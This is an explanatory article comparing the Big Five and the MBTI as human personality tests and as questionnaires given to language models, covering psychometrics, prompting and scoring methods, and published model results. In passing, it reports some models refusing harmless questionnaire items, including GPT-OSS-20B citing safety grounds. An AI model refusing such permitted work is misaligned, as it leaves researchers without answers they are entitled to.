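# The Big Five Inventory and the MBTI as personality tests for language models

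## What are the Big Five and the MBTI, and how does a language model take such a test?

The Big Five and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) are frameworks for describing human personality. The Big Five gives a person a score on each of five continuous traits. The MBTI gives one letter on each of four either-or scales, which places the person in one of sixteen types. Since about 2022, researchers have given large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, questionnaires from both frameworks to describe the models, compare them and try to predict how they will behave.

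The two kinds of result look very different, even for one and the same model. La Cava and Tagarelli (2024), in *Open Models, Closed Minds?*, tested twelve models that anyone could download in early 2024. One was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Its answers to a 60-item MBTI-style test made it an ENFJ: extraverted, intuitive, feeling, judging. Its answers to the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which runs from 1 to 5 on each trait, averaged 5.0 for conscientiousness, about 4.7 for agreeableness, about 3.5 for openness, 1.5 for neuroticism and at most 4.5 for extraversion. (La Cava and Tagarelli state the 5.0 outright; the other figures follow from percentage changes they report for the same model.)

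### Where the two frameworks came from

The MBTI started from a theory that the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung set out in *Psychological Types*. Jung held that people take in the world and reach decisions through a few basic functions, one of which usually dominates, and that each person turns mainly outward or inward. Katharine Cook Briggs, an American, was already working out her own scheme of temperaments when she read the book, which came out in English in 1923. She and her daughter, Isabel Briggs Myers, took three contrasts from Jung and added a fourth. During the Second World War they began turning the scheme into a questionnaire, hoping it would help women entering industrial work find jobs that suited them. Neither had formal training in psychology, and Myers learned how to build and score a test from the personnel head of a Philadelphia bank.

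Because the theory is about types, Myers cared more about which side of a scale a person fell on than about how far over they were, which is why the MBTI gives its results as letters.

The Big Five grew out of the lexical hypothesis, the idea that languages develop words for the differences between people that matter most. In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed 4,504 English adjectives for lasting, observable traits. Raymond Cattell reduced a similar list to 35 terms in the 1940s. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, at a US Air Force base, then analysed how officers had rated one another on Cattell's terms and found five dimensions. Lewis Goldberg coined the name "Big Five" in 1981. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae arrived at much the same five by expanding their own three-trait questionnaire.

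Most of this work uses factor analysis, which looks for a smaller number of dimensions that would account for the correlations between many ratings. For example, raters who call someone hard-working also tend to call that person prepared, and seldom messy. Psychologists therefore group these words together and call the group conscientiousness.

### What each framework measures

Pan and Zeng (2023), in *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?*, an early attempt to use the MBTI on models, explain the four pairs roughly like this:

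- Extraversion (E) or introversion (I): whether a person draws energy from company or from solitude.
- Sensing (S) or intuition (N): whether a person gathers information from concrete facts or from hunches and associations.
- Thinking (T) or feeling (F): how a person makes decisions.
- Judging (J) or perceiving (P): whether a person likes to plan or to stay flexible.

This version of the MBTI has 93 items, each with two options. In the printed example, option A is "Do you often act or speak very quickly without thinking?" Option B asks whether the respondent reasons things through before deciding and keeps emotion out of it. The respondent must choose one, a format psychologists call forced choice.

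On a Big Five item, the respondent usually gives a degree of agreement instead. Each item in the Big Five Inventory completes the sentence "I see myself as someone who" with a short phrase such as "is talkative". The respondent answers on a Likert scale, a row of graded options, here from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The table gives two of the inventory's items for each trait.

| Trait | What a high score suggests | Agreeing raises the score | Agreeing lowers the score |
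|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | curiosity, imagination, taste for new ideas | "Is curious about many different things" | "Prefers work that is routine" |
| Conscientiousness | diligence, self-control, attention to detail | "Does a thorough job" | "Tends to be lazy" |
| Extraversion | energy, boldness, sociability | "Is talkative" | "Tends to be quiet" |
| Agreeableness | kindness, willingness to cooperate | "Is helpful and unselfish with others" | "Starts quarrels with others" |
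| Neuroticism | proneness to anxiety, low mood and irritability | "Worries a lot" | "Is relaxed, handles stress well" |

### The questionnaires

The Big Five is a model of personality with five broad traits, which several questionnaires measure. The original Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items and gives a quick score on each trait. The revised BFI-2 has 60 items, twelve for each trait, and also divides each trait into three facets, which are narrower traits such as sociability and assertiveness within extraversion. Costa and McCrae's NEO PI-R, a commercial test with 240 items and six facets per trait, gives a detailed portrait of one person. The IPIP-NEO measures the same traits and facets with public-domain items, 300 in its best-known form and 120 in a shorter one. *FATE-5* (2026), a paper on steering the traits that models express, lists a questionnaire with only ten items.

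A long questionnaire tires a human respondent, but giving one to a language model takes little more than computing time. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues could therefore give 18 models the 300-item IPIP-NEO as the main test and add the 44-item BFI as a check on it. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

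For the MBTI, researchers have used the 93 two-option items or, like La Cava and Tagarelli, 60 statements from 16Personalities, a free website that reports MBTI-style letters but is not the official test. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026) applies the same 60 statements to models compressed by storing their numbers at lower precision. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) acknowledges criticism of the MBTI's reliability and validity but still uses it, arguing that four binary dimensions are easier to use and evaluate than five continuous ones.

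### Some measurement vocabulary

An item's keying describes whether agreeing with it raises the trait score (forward-keyed) or lowers it (reverse-keyed). For extraversion, "is talkative" is forward-keyed and "tends to be quiet" is reverse-keyed. Of the BFI's 44 items, 16 are reverse-keyed.

Reliability is consistency. If a person scores 4.2 for extraversion on Monday and 2.1 on Thursday, with nothing much having happened in between, the test is unreliable. Consistency across the items of one scale also counts, and the usual index of it is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

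alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

Alpha approaches 1 when respondents' scores on the items rise and fall together, because the variance of the total score is then much larger than the sum of the item variances. If the items are unrelated, alpha is around 0.

A test is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. An "agreeableness" scale that actually measures a habit of saying yes to everything can be perfectly reliable without being valid. Serapio-García and colleagues distinguish three kinds of validity. Convergent validity means that a score correlates with other measures of the same trait, as IPIP-NEO extraversion should with BFI extraversion. Discriminant validity means that the score correlates much less with measures of other traits, such as BFI agreeableness. Criterion validity means that the score correlates with something outside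 the test, as students' conscientiousness does with their grades.

Factor structure is the pattern of correlations among items that shows how many separate traits they measure. Suppose "worries a lot" correlated with "is talkative" as strongly as "is outgoing, sociable" does. The answers would then reflect fewer than five traits, even though the scoring key would still produce five scores.

In their systematic review *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) add the requirement of measurement invariance, which means that a test should measure the same thing in the same way in the groups it compares. If "is talkative" reflected sociability in people but only reply length in chatbots, a 4 from a person and a 4 from a chatbot would not mean the same thing. They treat this as a basic concern because it is unclear whether "personality" means the same thing for models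 as for humans.

### How a model takes the test

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To test the model, a researcher has to turn each item into a prompt, a text that an answer would naturally follow. La Cava and Tagarelli begin their BFI prompt by telling the model that it is taking part in a personality assessment. They then list the five answer options, ask for the one that "aligns best with your personality without overthinking", present the item, and end by asking the model not to add further remarks.

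Serapio-García and colleagues build each prompt from three blocks that they can vary separately: a preamble that gives context, the test item, and a closing block that presents the answer scale. In one example, the item is "I value cooperation over competition" and the scale runs from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). In another, the item is about being talkative and the options are the letters A to E.

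Researchers then read the model's answer by one of two methods. The simpler is to let the model write a reply and look for one of the options in it, but the reply may not contain a usable answer. Pan and Zeng had to exclude replies in which GPT-4 said it could not answer because it had no personality. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 psychological inventories to 22 models and chose the prompt wording that produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. They still had 53 missing results from DeepSeek-R1, apparently because of formatting errors, and 17 from GPT-OSS-20B, which refused on safety grounds or asked for more information about the user.

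In the other method, the researcher takes the probabilities that the model assigns to the option tokens at the point where the answer would begin, and records the most likely option. Pan and Zeng compare only two tokens, "A" and "B". Serapio-García and colleagues rank all the options on the scale by log probability, which gives the same order as ranking by probability. The model doesn't write a reply, so a refusal can't spoil the result. The method also works on a base model, which is trained only to predict text and may continue the questionnaire instead of answering it. An instruction-tuned model, which has had further training to follow instructions and act as an assistant, will more often answer. However, the researcher needs access to the probabilities, which not every company provides.

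Researchers score the answers by the same rules they use for humans. On the BFI, they subtract the answer to each reverse-keyed item from 6, so a 4 on "is sometimes shy, inhibited" counts as a 2 for extraversion. The trait score is then the average of that trait's eight to ten items. For the MBTI, Pan and Zeng count the answers for each letter in a pair and keep the letter with more. ChatGPT's answers split 12 to 9 for E over I, 21 to 6 for N over S, 15 to 8 for T over F and 12 to 10 for J over P, which made it an ENTJ.

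Three settings can change the outcome before scoring begins. One is whether each item gets a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains no earlier items or answers. La Cava and Tagarelli asked their items one at a time in random order, partly because some of their models could not process much text at once. Serapio-García and colleagues also scored each item separately, so that no item could influence the answer to another. Fedorinina and colleagues put the entire questionnaire into a single prompt. This is closer to what a person sees on paper, but the model then predicts each answer from text that includes its earlier answers, which may explain some of the consistency among them.

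Temperature controls how much chance affects what a model writes. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If "4" is twice as likely as "5" at a temperature of 1, it is about 2.7 times as likely at 0.7, and at 0.01 it is so much more likely that the model will write "4" every time. La Cava and Tagarelli ran their tests repeatedly at both 0.01 and 0.7. Llama-3-8B's MBTI type was ENFJ at both temperatures, but its Big Five scores changed. Neuroticism went up by 27%, to about 1.9, and conscientiousness fell from 5.0 to about 4.6. Temperature makes no difference if a researcher takes the most likely option directly from the probabilities, because it never changes which option is most likely.

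The third setting is the persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described person. Some researchers use it to see how far a model will go in playing a part. When La Cava and Tagarelli told Llama-3-8B that it was a human who consistently exhibits neuroticism, its score on that trait rose from 1.5 to the maximum of 5.0. Serapio-García and colleagues used personas to simulate many different respondents, which Cronbach's alpha and the validity correlations require, because a single model under a single prompt counts as only one. They put one of 50 short self-descriptions before the items, with details such as a favourite food or a mother who works at a bank. By combining these with different wordings of the instructions and the answer scale, they obtained 1,250 sets of answers from each model. They used the same combinations for every questionnaire so that they could pair the scores.

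### What evaluators want from the scores

Evaluators want such a test to describe a model and to predict its behaviour. Description needs less evidence. Fedorinina and colleagues use "personality" to mean only patterns in questionnaire answers, and a careful run of the questionnaire is enough to support a claim about those patterns. The practical interest lies in prediction. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, published by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García presents the team's method as a way to check how well an evaluation predicts what a model does in the real world.

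Both tests record how a model describes itself, which is easy to confuse with how it behaves. La Cava and Tagarelli interpret ENFJ, the most common result among their models, as an inclination to inspire and support others, and compare it to the role of a teacher. That is a claim about behavior, but the evidence for it is sixty ratings of agreement. Likewise, Llama-3-8B's score of 5.0 for conscientiousness means that it strongly agreed that it "does a thorough job" and strongly disagreed that it "tends to be lazy". Testing whether it does a thorough job would require giving it tasks and checking its work.

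## How do the two compare as tests of people?

Psychologists have evaluated both tests on people for decades, and most of their objections to the MBTI concern the letters it assigns. The numerical scores behind those letters are about as consistent as Big Five scores and measure much the same things as four of the five traits. Converting the scores to letters loses information, and the MBTI has no scale for the fifth trait, neuroticism.

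### Four traits in common

*Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (McCrae and Costa, 1989) compared the MBTI scores of 468 adults with their Big Five scores from self-reports and peer ratings. It concluded that the four MBTI scales measure aspects of four of the five traits, and that Jung's theory gives no sound basis for interpreting the scales. McCrae and Costa had a stake in the result because they had written a rival questionnaire, but the MBTI's publisher now reports the same match between scales and traits.

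The MBTI's publisher, The Myers-Briggs Company, cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Arneson that pools seven samples totaling 2,243 people. In the table, a positive number means the trait goes with the second letter of the pair, and a negative number means it goes with the first.

| MBTI scale | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E–I | −.79 | −.12 | −.07 | −.06 | .27 |
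| S–N | .06 | .65 | .04 | −.22 | .01 |
| T–F | .14 | .10 | .42 | −.26 | .16 |
| J–P | .09 | .25 | −.01 | −.53 | .09 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two scores have in common. The share is 62% for E–I and Big Five extraversion, so these are close to being the same scale. It is 42% for S–N and openness, 28% for J–P and conscientiousness, and only 18% for T–F and agreeableness, so a "T" is a weak guide to how agreeable someone is. Arneson corrected the correlations for unreliability by estimating how high they would be if both tests measured without error, so raw correlations tend to be lower.

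In 1994, MacDonald, Anderson and colleagues published correlations between the MBTI and the broad Big Five traits, from 161 women and 48 men in introductory psychology. MBTI extraversion correlated with Big Five extraversion at .68 among the women and .58 among the men. Judging correlated with conscientiousness at .49 and .56, and thinking with agreeableness at −.41 and −.60. Furnham, Moutafi and Crump (2003) also found correlations between these pairs among 900 people. In *Correlations between the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator and the Neo Personality Inventory Facets* (1995), MacDonald, Anderson and colleagues found only low to moderate correlations with the narrower facets of neuroticism, extraversion and openness.

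Of the four MBTI scales, judging–perceiving matches the Big Five least closely. In *How accurate are popular personality test frameworks at predicting life outcomes?*, Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka (2024) gave people in the United States their own Big Five and MBTI-style tests. Judging was associated with high conscientiousness, low extraversion and low openness. Together, those three traits predicted it with an accuracy of only 0.43, where 1 is perfect, so part of what the scale picks up is either noise or something outside the Big Five.

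Neuroticism has no MBTI counterpart. The largest correlation in its column, .27 with introversion, accounts for only 7% of the variance, and even that probably reflects the overlap between neuroticism and Big Five extraversion. In the data from Ferretti and colleagues, neuroticism correlated at −.33 with MBTI-style extraversion and at −.28 with Big Five extraversion. The Myers-Briggs Company explains that neuroticism was never part of Jung's or Myers's theory. Some researchers who work with types have added it. *Assessing the Power of the Francis Psychological Type and Emotional Temperament Scales*, a paper on burnout among Catholic priests in Portugal, uses a questionnaire that adds an emotional temperament scale to the four type scales.

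### How consistent the scores are

The main questionnaires of both frameworks clear .70, the usual minimum for Cronbach's alpha. The table below also gives the retest correlation, which compares people's scores at two sittings. The MBTI's publisher, The Myers-Briggs Company, supplies the figures for the current version. Its *MBTI Form M Manual Supplement* (Schaubhut, Herk and Thompson, 2009) gives the figures for Form M, the 93-item version, and also lists figures for the NEO questionnaires. The BFI figures come from John and Srivastava's 1999 review, *The Big Five Trait Taxonomy*.

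| Questionnaire | Alpha | Retest correlation | Time between sittings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBTI, current version | .87 to .89 | .81 to .86 | up to 15 weeks |
| MBTI Form M, 1998 manual | .91 to .92 | .94 to .97 | 4 weeks |
| MBTI Form M, 2004–2008 sample | – | .67 to .76 | 4 weeks to 6 months |
| NEO PI-R (alpha) and its short form (retest) | .86 to .92 | .75 to .83 | 3 months |
| BFI | .75 to .90 | .80 to .90 | 3 months |

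Schaubhut and colleagues conclude that the MBTI is at least as reliable as the other tests. That is fair for alpha, but their retest comparison favors the MBTI because it uses a four-week interval for the MBTI and a three-month interval for the Big Five. After four weeks, people remember more of their answers and have had less time to change. The later Form M sample is a closer match because it included 139 people who retook the test after four weeks to six months. Their correlations were a little below those of the Big Five, though the current version of the MBTI does better.

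Outside researchers also find MBTI scores fairly reliable. Capraro and Capraro (2002) pooled reliability figures from published MBTI studies and found them generally strong, with some variation. Only 14 of the 210 studies they examined had reported reliability for their own data. Randall, Isaacson and Ciro (2017) found only three retest studies suitable for pooling. The combined correlation was at least .75 for three of the scales but .61 for thinking–feeling.

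Big Five tests vary in reliability too, especially the short ones. *Four broad temperament dimensions* reports alphas from .84 for neuroticism to .66 for openness on the NEO-FFI, the 60-item short form of the NEO PI-R. A habit of agreeing with everything can also inflate alpha if most of a scale's items are forward-keyed. Soto and John gave each trait in the BFI-2 (2017) six forward-keyed and six reverse-keyed items so that this habit cancels out of the trait score.

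### Why the letters change

David Pittenger, a psychometric researcher, reported in 1993 that between 39% and 76% of people get a different MBTI type when they retake the test after five weeks. *A Critique of The Myers Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* quotes his later advice of "extreme caution" in using the test for counselling. Even fairly reliable scores can produce retest figures like these.

Suppose that the scores on a scale follow a bell curve, that the retest correlation is r, and that the cut between the two letters is at the median. The chance that a person gets the same letter twice is then

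1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula has a geometric explanation. With both scores in standard units, the second equals r times the first plus √(1 − r²) times an independent random part. If we plot each person with the first score on one axis and the random part on the other, the points form a round cloud, spread evenly in all directions from the centre. The cutoff between the two letters at the first sitting is a line through the centre, and the cutoff at the second is another, at an angle of arccos(r) to the first. Only people in the two wedges of that angle between the lines change letter. These wedges take up arccos(r)/π of the circle, so the share of people who keep their letter is 1 − arccos(r)/π.

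If an MBTI scale has a retest correlation of 0.85, a person's chance of keeping the same letter on a retest is about 0.823. If the four scales are independent, the chance of keeping all four letters is 0.823 to the fourth power, or about 46%.

Real results are close to what the formula predicts. The Myers-Briggs Company reports that just over half of people keep their whole type, while the formula gives 43% based on the company's own retest correlations. The gap is not surprising, since the real cutoffs need not be at the median and the scales are not fully independent. On Form G, an older version of the MBTI, about 83% of people kept any given letter when retested within nine months, and about 50% kept all four. After more than nine months, the figures fell to about 75% and 36%. Pittenger's range, in which 39% to 76% of people change type, also fits. By the formula, those figures correspond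 to retest correlations of about .93 and .59 on each scale, both within the range that Schaubhut and colleagues give for Form M.

The publisher points out that keeping all four letters half the time is eight times the 1 in 16 expected by chance. This rules out random assignment, but anyone who uses the type as a lasting description needs it to be much more stable. For 90% of people to keep all four letters, each scale would need a retest correlation of about 0.997, far higher than any personality questionnaire achieves.

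A Big Five test would do no better if its users also split people into "high" and "low" groups on each trait. Given the three-month NEO correlations in the table above, only about 31% of people would keep all five labels when retested. The company therefore has a point when it objects that critics expect the whole MBTI type to show a consistency that nobody reports for the Big Five. But Big Five researchers normally keep the numerical scores, so the problem seldom arises.

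### What a letter leaves out

Even when someone takes the test only once, an MBTI letter contains less information than the score behind it. If extraversion were scored from 0 to 100 with a cutoff at 50, people who scored 49 and 51 would get opposite letters despite answering almost identically, while people who scored 51 and 99 would get the same letter.

Splitting a normally distributed score at its median multiplies its correlation with any linearly related outcome by √(2/π), or about 0.80. A correlation of .30 becomes .24, and the score explains 36% less of the variance in the outcome.

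The cut would do less harm if people fell into two distinct groups, which would give a graph of their scores two humps. McCrae and Costa found no support for such types in their sample, and Ferretti and colleagues' scores formed approximate bell curves, with most people near the middle. Some earlier researchers had reported two humps in MBTI scores. Bess and Harvey (2002), in *Bimodal Score Distributions and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator*, traced them to the scoring software, which by default estimated each score on a coarse grid of ten points. When they scored about 12,000 people on a grid of 50 points, most of the scores were near the middle.

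Types could exist even if the scores on each scale form a single hump, because two bell-shaped groups of equal size and spread merge into one hump when their averages are no more than two standard deviations apart. But with that much overlap, a cutoff in the middle would give at least 16% of people the wrong letter on each scale, so the letters would still be a poor way to report the types.

In a letter replying to Ferretti and colleagues, the MBTI's publisher defends the type letters by comparing them to handedness, since people can use both hands but prefer one. The comparison doesn't help much, because most people clearly prefer one hand, and MBTI scores don't show that most people have similarly clear preferences. The publisher also notes that the test rates the clarity of each preference from slight to very clear, and that people who change one letter usually change the one that was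 least clear. The clarity rating is a rough version of the continuous score, so it restores some of the information lost by using letters.

### How well each predicts people's lives

To compare the two frameworks as predictors, Ferretti and colleagues asked 559 people about roughly 40 matters, including life satisfaction, exercise, income, promotions and criminal convictions. They tried to predict each answer from personality scores. They fitted each prediction on nine-tenths of the people and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing. Testing on people left out of the fitting kept the Big Five from gaining an advantage just by having more scores to fit.

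Average accuracy, on a scale similar to a correlation, was 0.23 for the Big Five and 0.11 for the four MBTI-style letters. Astrological sun signs predicted nothing. Replacing the letters with continuous scores raised their accuracy from 0.11 to 0.15, and removing neuroticism from the Big Five lowered its accuracy from 0.23 to 0.18. These two differences accounted for most of the gap, and Ferretti and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining 0.03 could be a fluke. Adding the MBTI-style results to the Big Five did not improve accuracy.

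The choice of outcomes in this comparison may have favored neuroticism. Several were people's own ratings of their satisfaction, and others concerned suicidality and the impact of trauma. Neuroticism consists partly of distress, so it is likely to correlate with answers to questions about distress.

The publisher's main objection is that the study did not use the MBTI, so the exact figures may not hold for the official test. Among 118 participants who remembered a type from an earlier test, the new test matched 72% of the letters and all four letters for only 32% of people, although faulty memory and poor online tests could explain part of the mismatch. The objection matters less for the loss from turning scores into letters, which follows from arithmetic. Multiplying 0.15 by 0.80 gives 0.12, close to the 0.11 that Ferretti and colleagues observed. The official test also turns scores into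 letters, so it should lose about as much. The publisher also cites other research in which adding the MBTI to the Big Five did improve predictions, for example of trust.

The company also argues that the MBTI was never meant for prediction. It describes the test as an aid to self-understanding and tells employers not to use it for hiring or for assigning people to teams, because respondents can easily see what each item measures, the test has no scale for detecting dishonest answers, and a preference is not a skill, so an introvert may be very good at public speaking. Respondents can also see what Big Five items measure, and few job applicants would agree that they tend to be lazy. Users who follow the company's advice are not misusing the MBTI, but they have no grounds for predicting performance from the four letters. The company says there have been no meaningful studies of whether the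 test predicts performance.

Anderson, Kulas and Thompson (2018) had 160 students rate imaginary managers of each MBTI type, then compared the results with other people's ratings of 4,450 real managers whose types were known. The ratings agreed when the types matched and diverged when they were opposite. The types therefore relate to what other people notice, as expected given how much the MBTI scales overlap with the Big Five, but the study doesn't show that types work better than scores.

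Schaubhut (2013) tested whether MBTI descriptions are like horoscopes, flattering and vague enough to fit anybody, by asking 1,886 people to rate several type descriptions. For all sixteen types, the description that matched people's test result got the highest average rating. This counts against the comparison with horoscopes, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because the matching description largely repeats what people have just said about themselves.

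Flattery may still help explain why the MBTI is popular. In a follow-up by Ferretti and colleagues with 236 people, 19% disagreed that their Big Five report made them feel good about their personality, compared with 10% for the MBTI-style report. "Thinking" is a kinder label than "low agreeableness", and the MBTI-style report doesn't tell people whether they are neurotic.

### Where the Big Five is weak

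An accuracy of 0.23 means that the Big Five accounted for about 5% of the differences between people on a typical outcome. The links are small but fairly dependable. *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?* (Soto, 2019) tried to repeat 78 published findings and succeeded with 87% of them, though the effects were typically about three-quarters of their original size.

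Single actions are harder to predict. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that correlations between trait scores and behaviour in a particular situation rarely exceed about .30. Defenders of traits replied that a trait describes what someone does on average. Suppose that a conscientiousness score correlates at .20 with whether a student hands in any one assignment on time, and that punctuality on one assignment correlates at .15 with punctuality on another. The score's correlation with the student's average over twenty assignments is then about .46. A trait score can therefore be useful for predicting behaviour over many occasions even when it is nearly useless for predicting behaviour on one of them.

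The five traits may not describe everyone. McCrae, Terracciano and many collaborators (2005) found them in 50 cultures, but their raters were college students. Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013), in *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, gave a translated BFI to 632 adults among the Tsimane, who live by foraging and farming in the Bolivian Amazon. Answers to items for the same trait did not correlate well, and the expected five factors did not appear. They also did not appear when another 430 adults rated their spouses.

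Gurven and colleagues looked for simpler explanations for the poor fit. When they dropped the reverse-keyed items, which can confuse people who are new to questionnaires, they found factors resembling extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, but the five-trait model still fitted poorly. It fitted no better among the Tsimane who had been to school or spoke Spanish. The team proposed two broad factors instead, prosociality and industriousness, and suggested that people in small societies have fewer separate ways to differ. Evidence from one such society is not conclusive, but it does show that a test can produce five scores where people don't have five corresponding traits.

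Big Five tests also have problems in familiar settings. Furnham and colleagues (2011) call the NEO PI-R arguably the leading measure of the five traits, but say its "Achilles' heel" is that confirmatory factor analysis does not support its model. Researchers using this method specify in advance which trait each item or facet belongs to, and usually assume that it has no direct link with the others. Real items usually do have such links. Assertiveness, for example, goes with extraversion but also, to some extent, with low agreeableness. Methods that allow these overlaps recover the five traits much more easily. By contrast, the Myers-Briggs Company can cite a 2003 confirmatory analysis of Form G by Bess, Harvey and Swartz that supported the MBTI's four scales, although a 1985 study of 1,291 students had found six factors. Such support shows that the items group as intended, but not that people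 come in types.

Researchers disagree even on whether there are five factors. Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2004) compared lexical studies of personality adjectives in seven languages, including Korean, Hungarian and Italian. They found a sixth factor, honesty–humility, with sincere and fair people at one end and greedy, sly and boastful people at the other. It became the "H" in HEXACO, a six-trait model that some researchers have also used to test language models. De Raad and colleagues (2010) compared 14 sets of personality adjectives and found that only extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness appeared reliably across languages. The number of factors researchers find depends partly on which words they include and how strictly they require the factors to match.

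The Big Five also explains little, because it has no agreed account of what produces the traits. Furnham and colleagues treat it as unsettled whether the traits have any basis in the brain. The MBTI at least started from a theory, though the evidence has not supported it well. The five factors also come from comparing many people. They show that people who work hard tend to be tidy, but not that a single quantity inside each person causes both.

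## What has the MBTI shown when given to language models?

Chat models that take an MBTI-style questionnaire usually score as extraverted, intuitive and judging, and most often as ENFJ. It is hard to conclude much more, because many of the letters depend on one or two answers, and several of the questionnaires that researchers call the MBTI measure something else.

### The first six types

In 2023, Pan and Zeng gave the MBTI's 93 two-option items to six models. The table gives the number of answers for each letter.

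| Model | Type | E–I | S–N | T–F | J–P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ENTJ | 12–9 | 6–21 | 15–8 | 12–10 |
| GPT-4 | INTJ | 5–10 | 9–16 | 15–7 | 14–4 |
| Bloom 7B | ISTJ | 8–13 | 14–12 | 13–11 | 12–10 |
| Baichuan 7B | ENFP | 15–6 | 13–14 | 10–13 | 9–13 |
| Baichuan 13B | INFP | 9–12 | 12–15 | 11–12 | 11–11 |
| OpenLlama 7B | INFJ | 10–11 | 10–16 | 9–15 | 14–8 |

GPT-4's row adds up to only 80 answers because Pan and Zeng left out its refusals.

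Most of these margins are too small to show a leaning, although the models may well give the same answers every time. Only two of the 24 splits, ChatGPT's 21 to 6 for intuition and GPT-4's 14 to 4 for judging, are so lopsided that tossing a coin for every item would produce them less than 5% of the time. With 24 splits, chance alone could easily produce one that lopsided.

Small changes to the prompt were enough to change Bloom's type from ISTJ to INTP. When Pan and Zeng told the model that it was outgoing, inventive and spontaneous, one answer moved from sensing to intuition, which left a 13–13 tie, and ties went to the second letter. Two answers moved from judging to perceiving. The extraversion score did not change, although the word "outgoing" should have affected that score most. When Pan and Zeng instead showed Bloom three questions with answers filled in, one answer moved on each of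 the same two scales, and both scales tied, which again gave INTP.

ChatGPT reacted very differently to a role description in the prompt, changing from ENTJ to INFP and choosing introversion in 20 of its 21 answers on the first scale. Pan and Zeng attribute the difference to instruction tuning, which ChatGPT had and Bloom largely lacked. The test can therefore clearly reflect a role given to an instruction-tuned model, which makes it harder to know what the model's type means when the prompt assigns no role.

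Pan and Zeng also trained Bloom and a Llama model further on three kinds of text. They concluded that exam questions strengthen "thinking", but their figures for Llama don't support this. Its thinking count rose from 9 to 10 with exam questions, but to 11 with Chinese Wikipedia and to 12 with a set of questions and answers. They still recommend using the T score as a sign of a model's proficiency and the J score as a sign of its ability to plan, mainly because GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored high on T and GPT-4 scored high on J. Overall, though, they call the MBTI only a "rough indicator", and in one heading they describe it as "just pseudo-science".

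Other researchers got a different type for ChatGPT. An early version of *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023), then titled *ChatGPT an ENFJ, Bard an ISTJ*, found ENFJ in several languages and with reworded questions. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, reviewed the early research and found no consensus on results even for the same model, which they put down to differences in method, prompts and settings. (Their review lists Pan and Zeng's result for ChatGPT as ENFJ too, but the table has ENTJ.)

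### Training a model to be a type

In *Machine Mindset*, Cui, Lv and colleagues (2023) set out to build a language model for each MBTI type. They started from Alpaca, a public set of instructions for training chatbots. They had ChatGPT choose which of the four letter pairs best suited each instruction and write an answer for each side of the pair, such as a "thinking" answer and a "feeling" one. ChatGPT assigned most of the instructions to sensing–intuition and very few to extraversion–introversion.

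The team made an INFP model by training it on the I, N, F and P answers, and then on questions and answers in which an INFP describes itself. Finally, they trained it to prefer one side's answers to the other's. They did this for all sixteen types in English and Chinese.

Cui and colleagues report that the finished models got the intended types on a slightly reworded MBTI questionnaire. This is weak evidence of a lasting personality, because the second stage of training closely resembled the test. A model that has learned to describe itself as an INFP should be able to answer a questionnaire as one. They acknowledge that the questionnaire results are only a "reference point". They also claim that performance on law, patent and IQ tests matched the types, but give no scores.

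Models need little training to describe themselves as an MBTI type. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) removes 60% of a model's connections, choosing different ones for different types. When asked for its MBTI type, one of the resulting models replied that it was an INFP and added that people often see INFPs as dreamers with a rich inner world. Stock descriptions like this are common on the internet, so the model probably learned it before any connections were removed.

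Getting a model to answer consistently as a type is harder. *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (2026) builds agents around Jung's functions and scores them on the MBTI-70 questionnaire. For an ISFP agent, the match with sensing rose from 41% under the baseline method to 73% under the new one, but the match with feeling fell from 80% to 56%.

### The official form and the claims about safety

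Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, ran the most ambitious of these studies. They used an official questionnaire, the 93-item Form M. (They call it the most recent version, but The Myers-Briggs Company released a newer one in 2018.)

They first checked whether a model's answers stay the same when the two options swap places. Their measure was Cohen's kappa:

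kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues tried numbers and letters as option labels, example answers with and without the option's text, and the Chinese and English forms. Across eleven models, the highest kappa in any of these settings was 0.49. On the Chinese form, which they went on to use, the median was about 0.12. If a model picks each option half the time, a kappa of 0.12 means that about 56% of its answers stayed the same after the swap, compared with 50% by chance.

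To address this, they shuffled the options and averaged over many runs. Some models' results settled in fewer than ten runs, and all settled by 30. Averaging cancels out a preference for the first option, but a steady average can still mean very little. Suppose a model picks the first option on nine-tenths of the items, regardless of their content, and the extraverted option on the rest. Its average would settle at 55% extraverted, with an error of about two percentage points after 30 runs, so the model would count as an extravert because of about two items out of 21.

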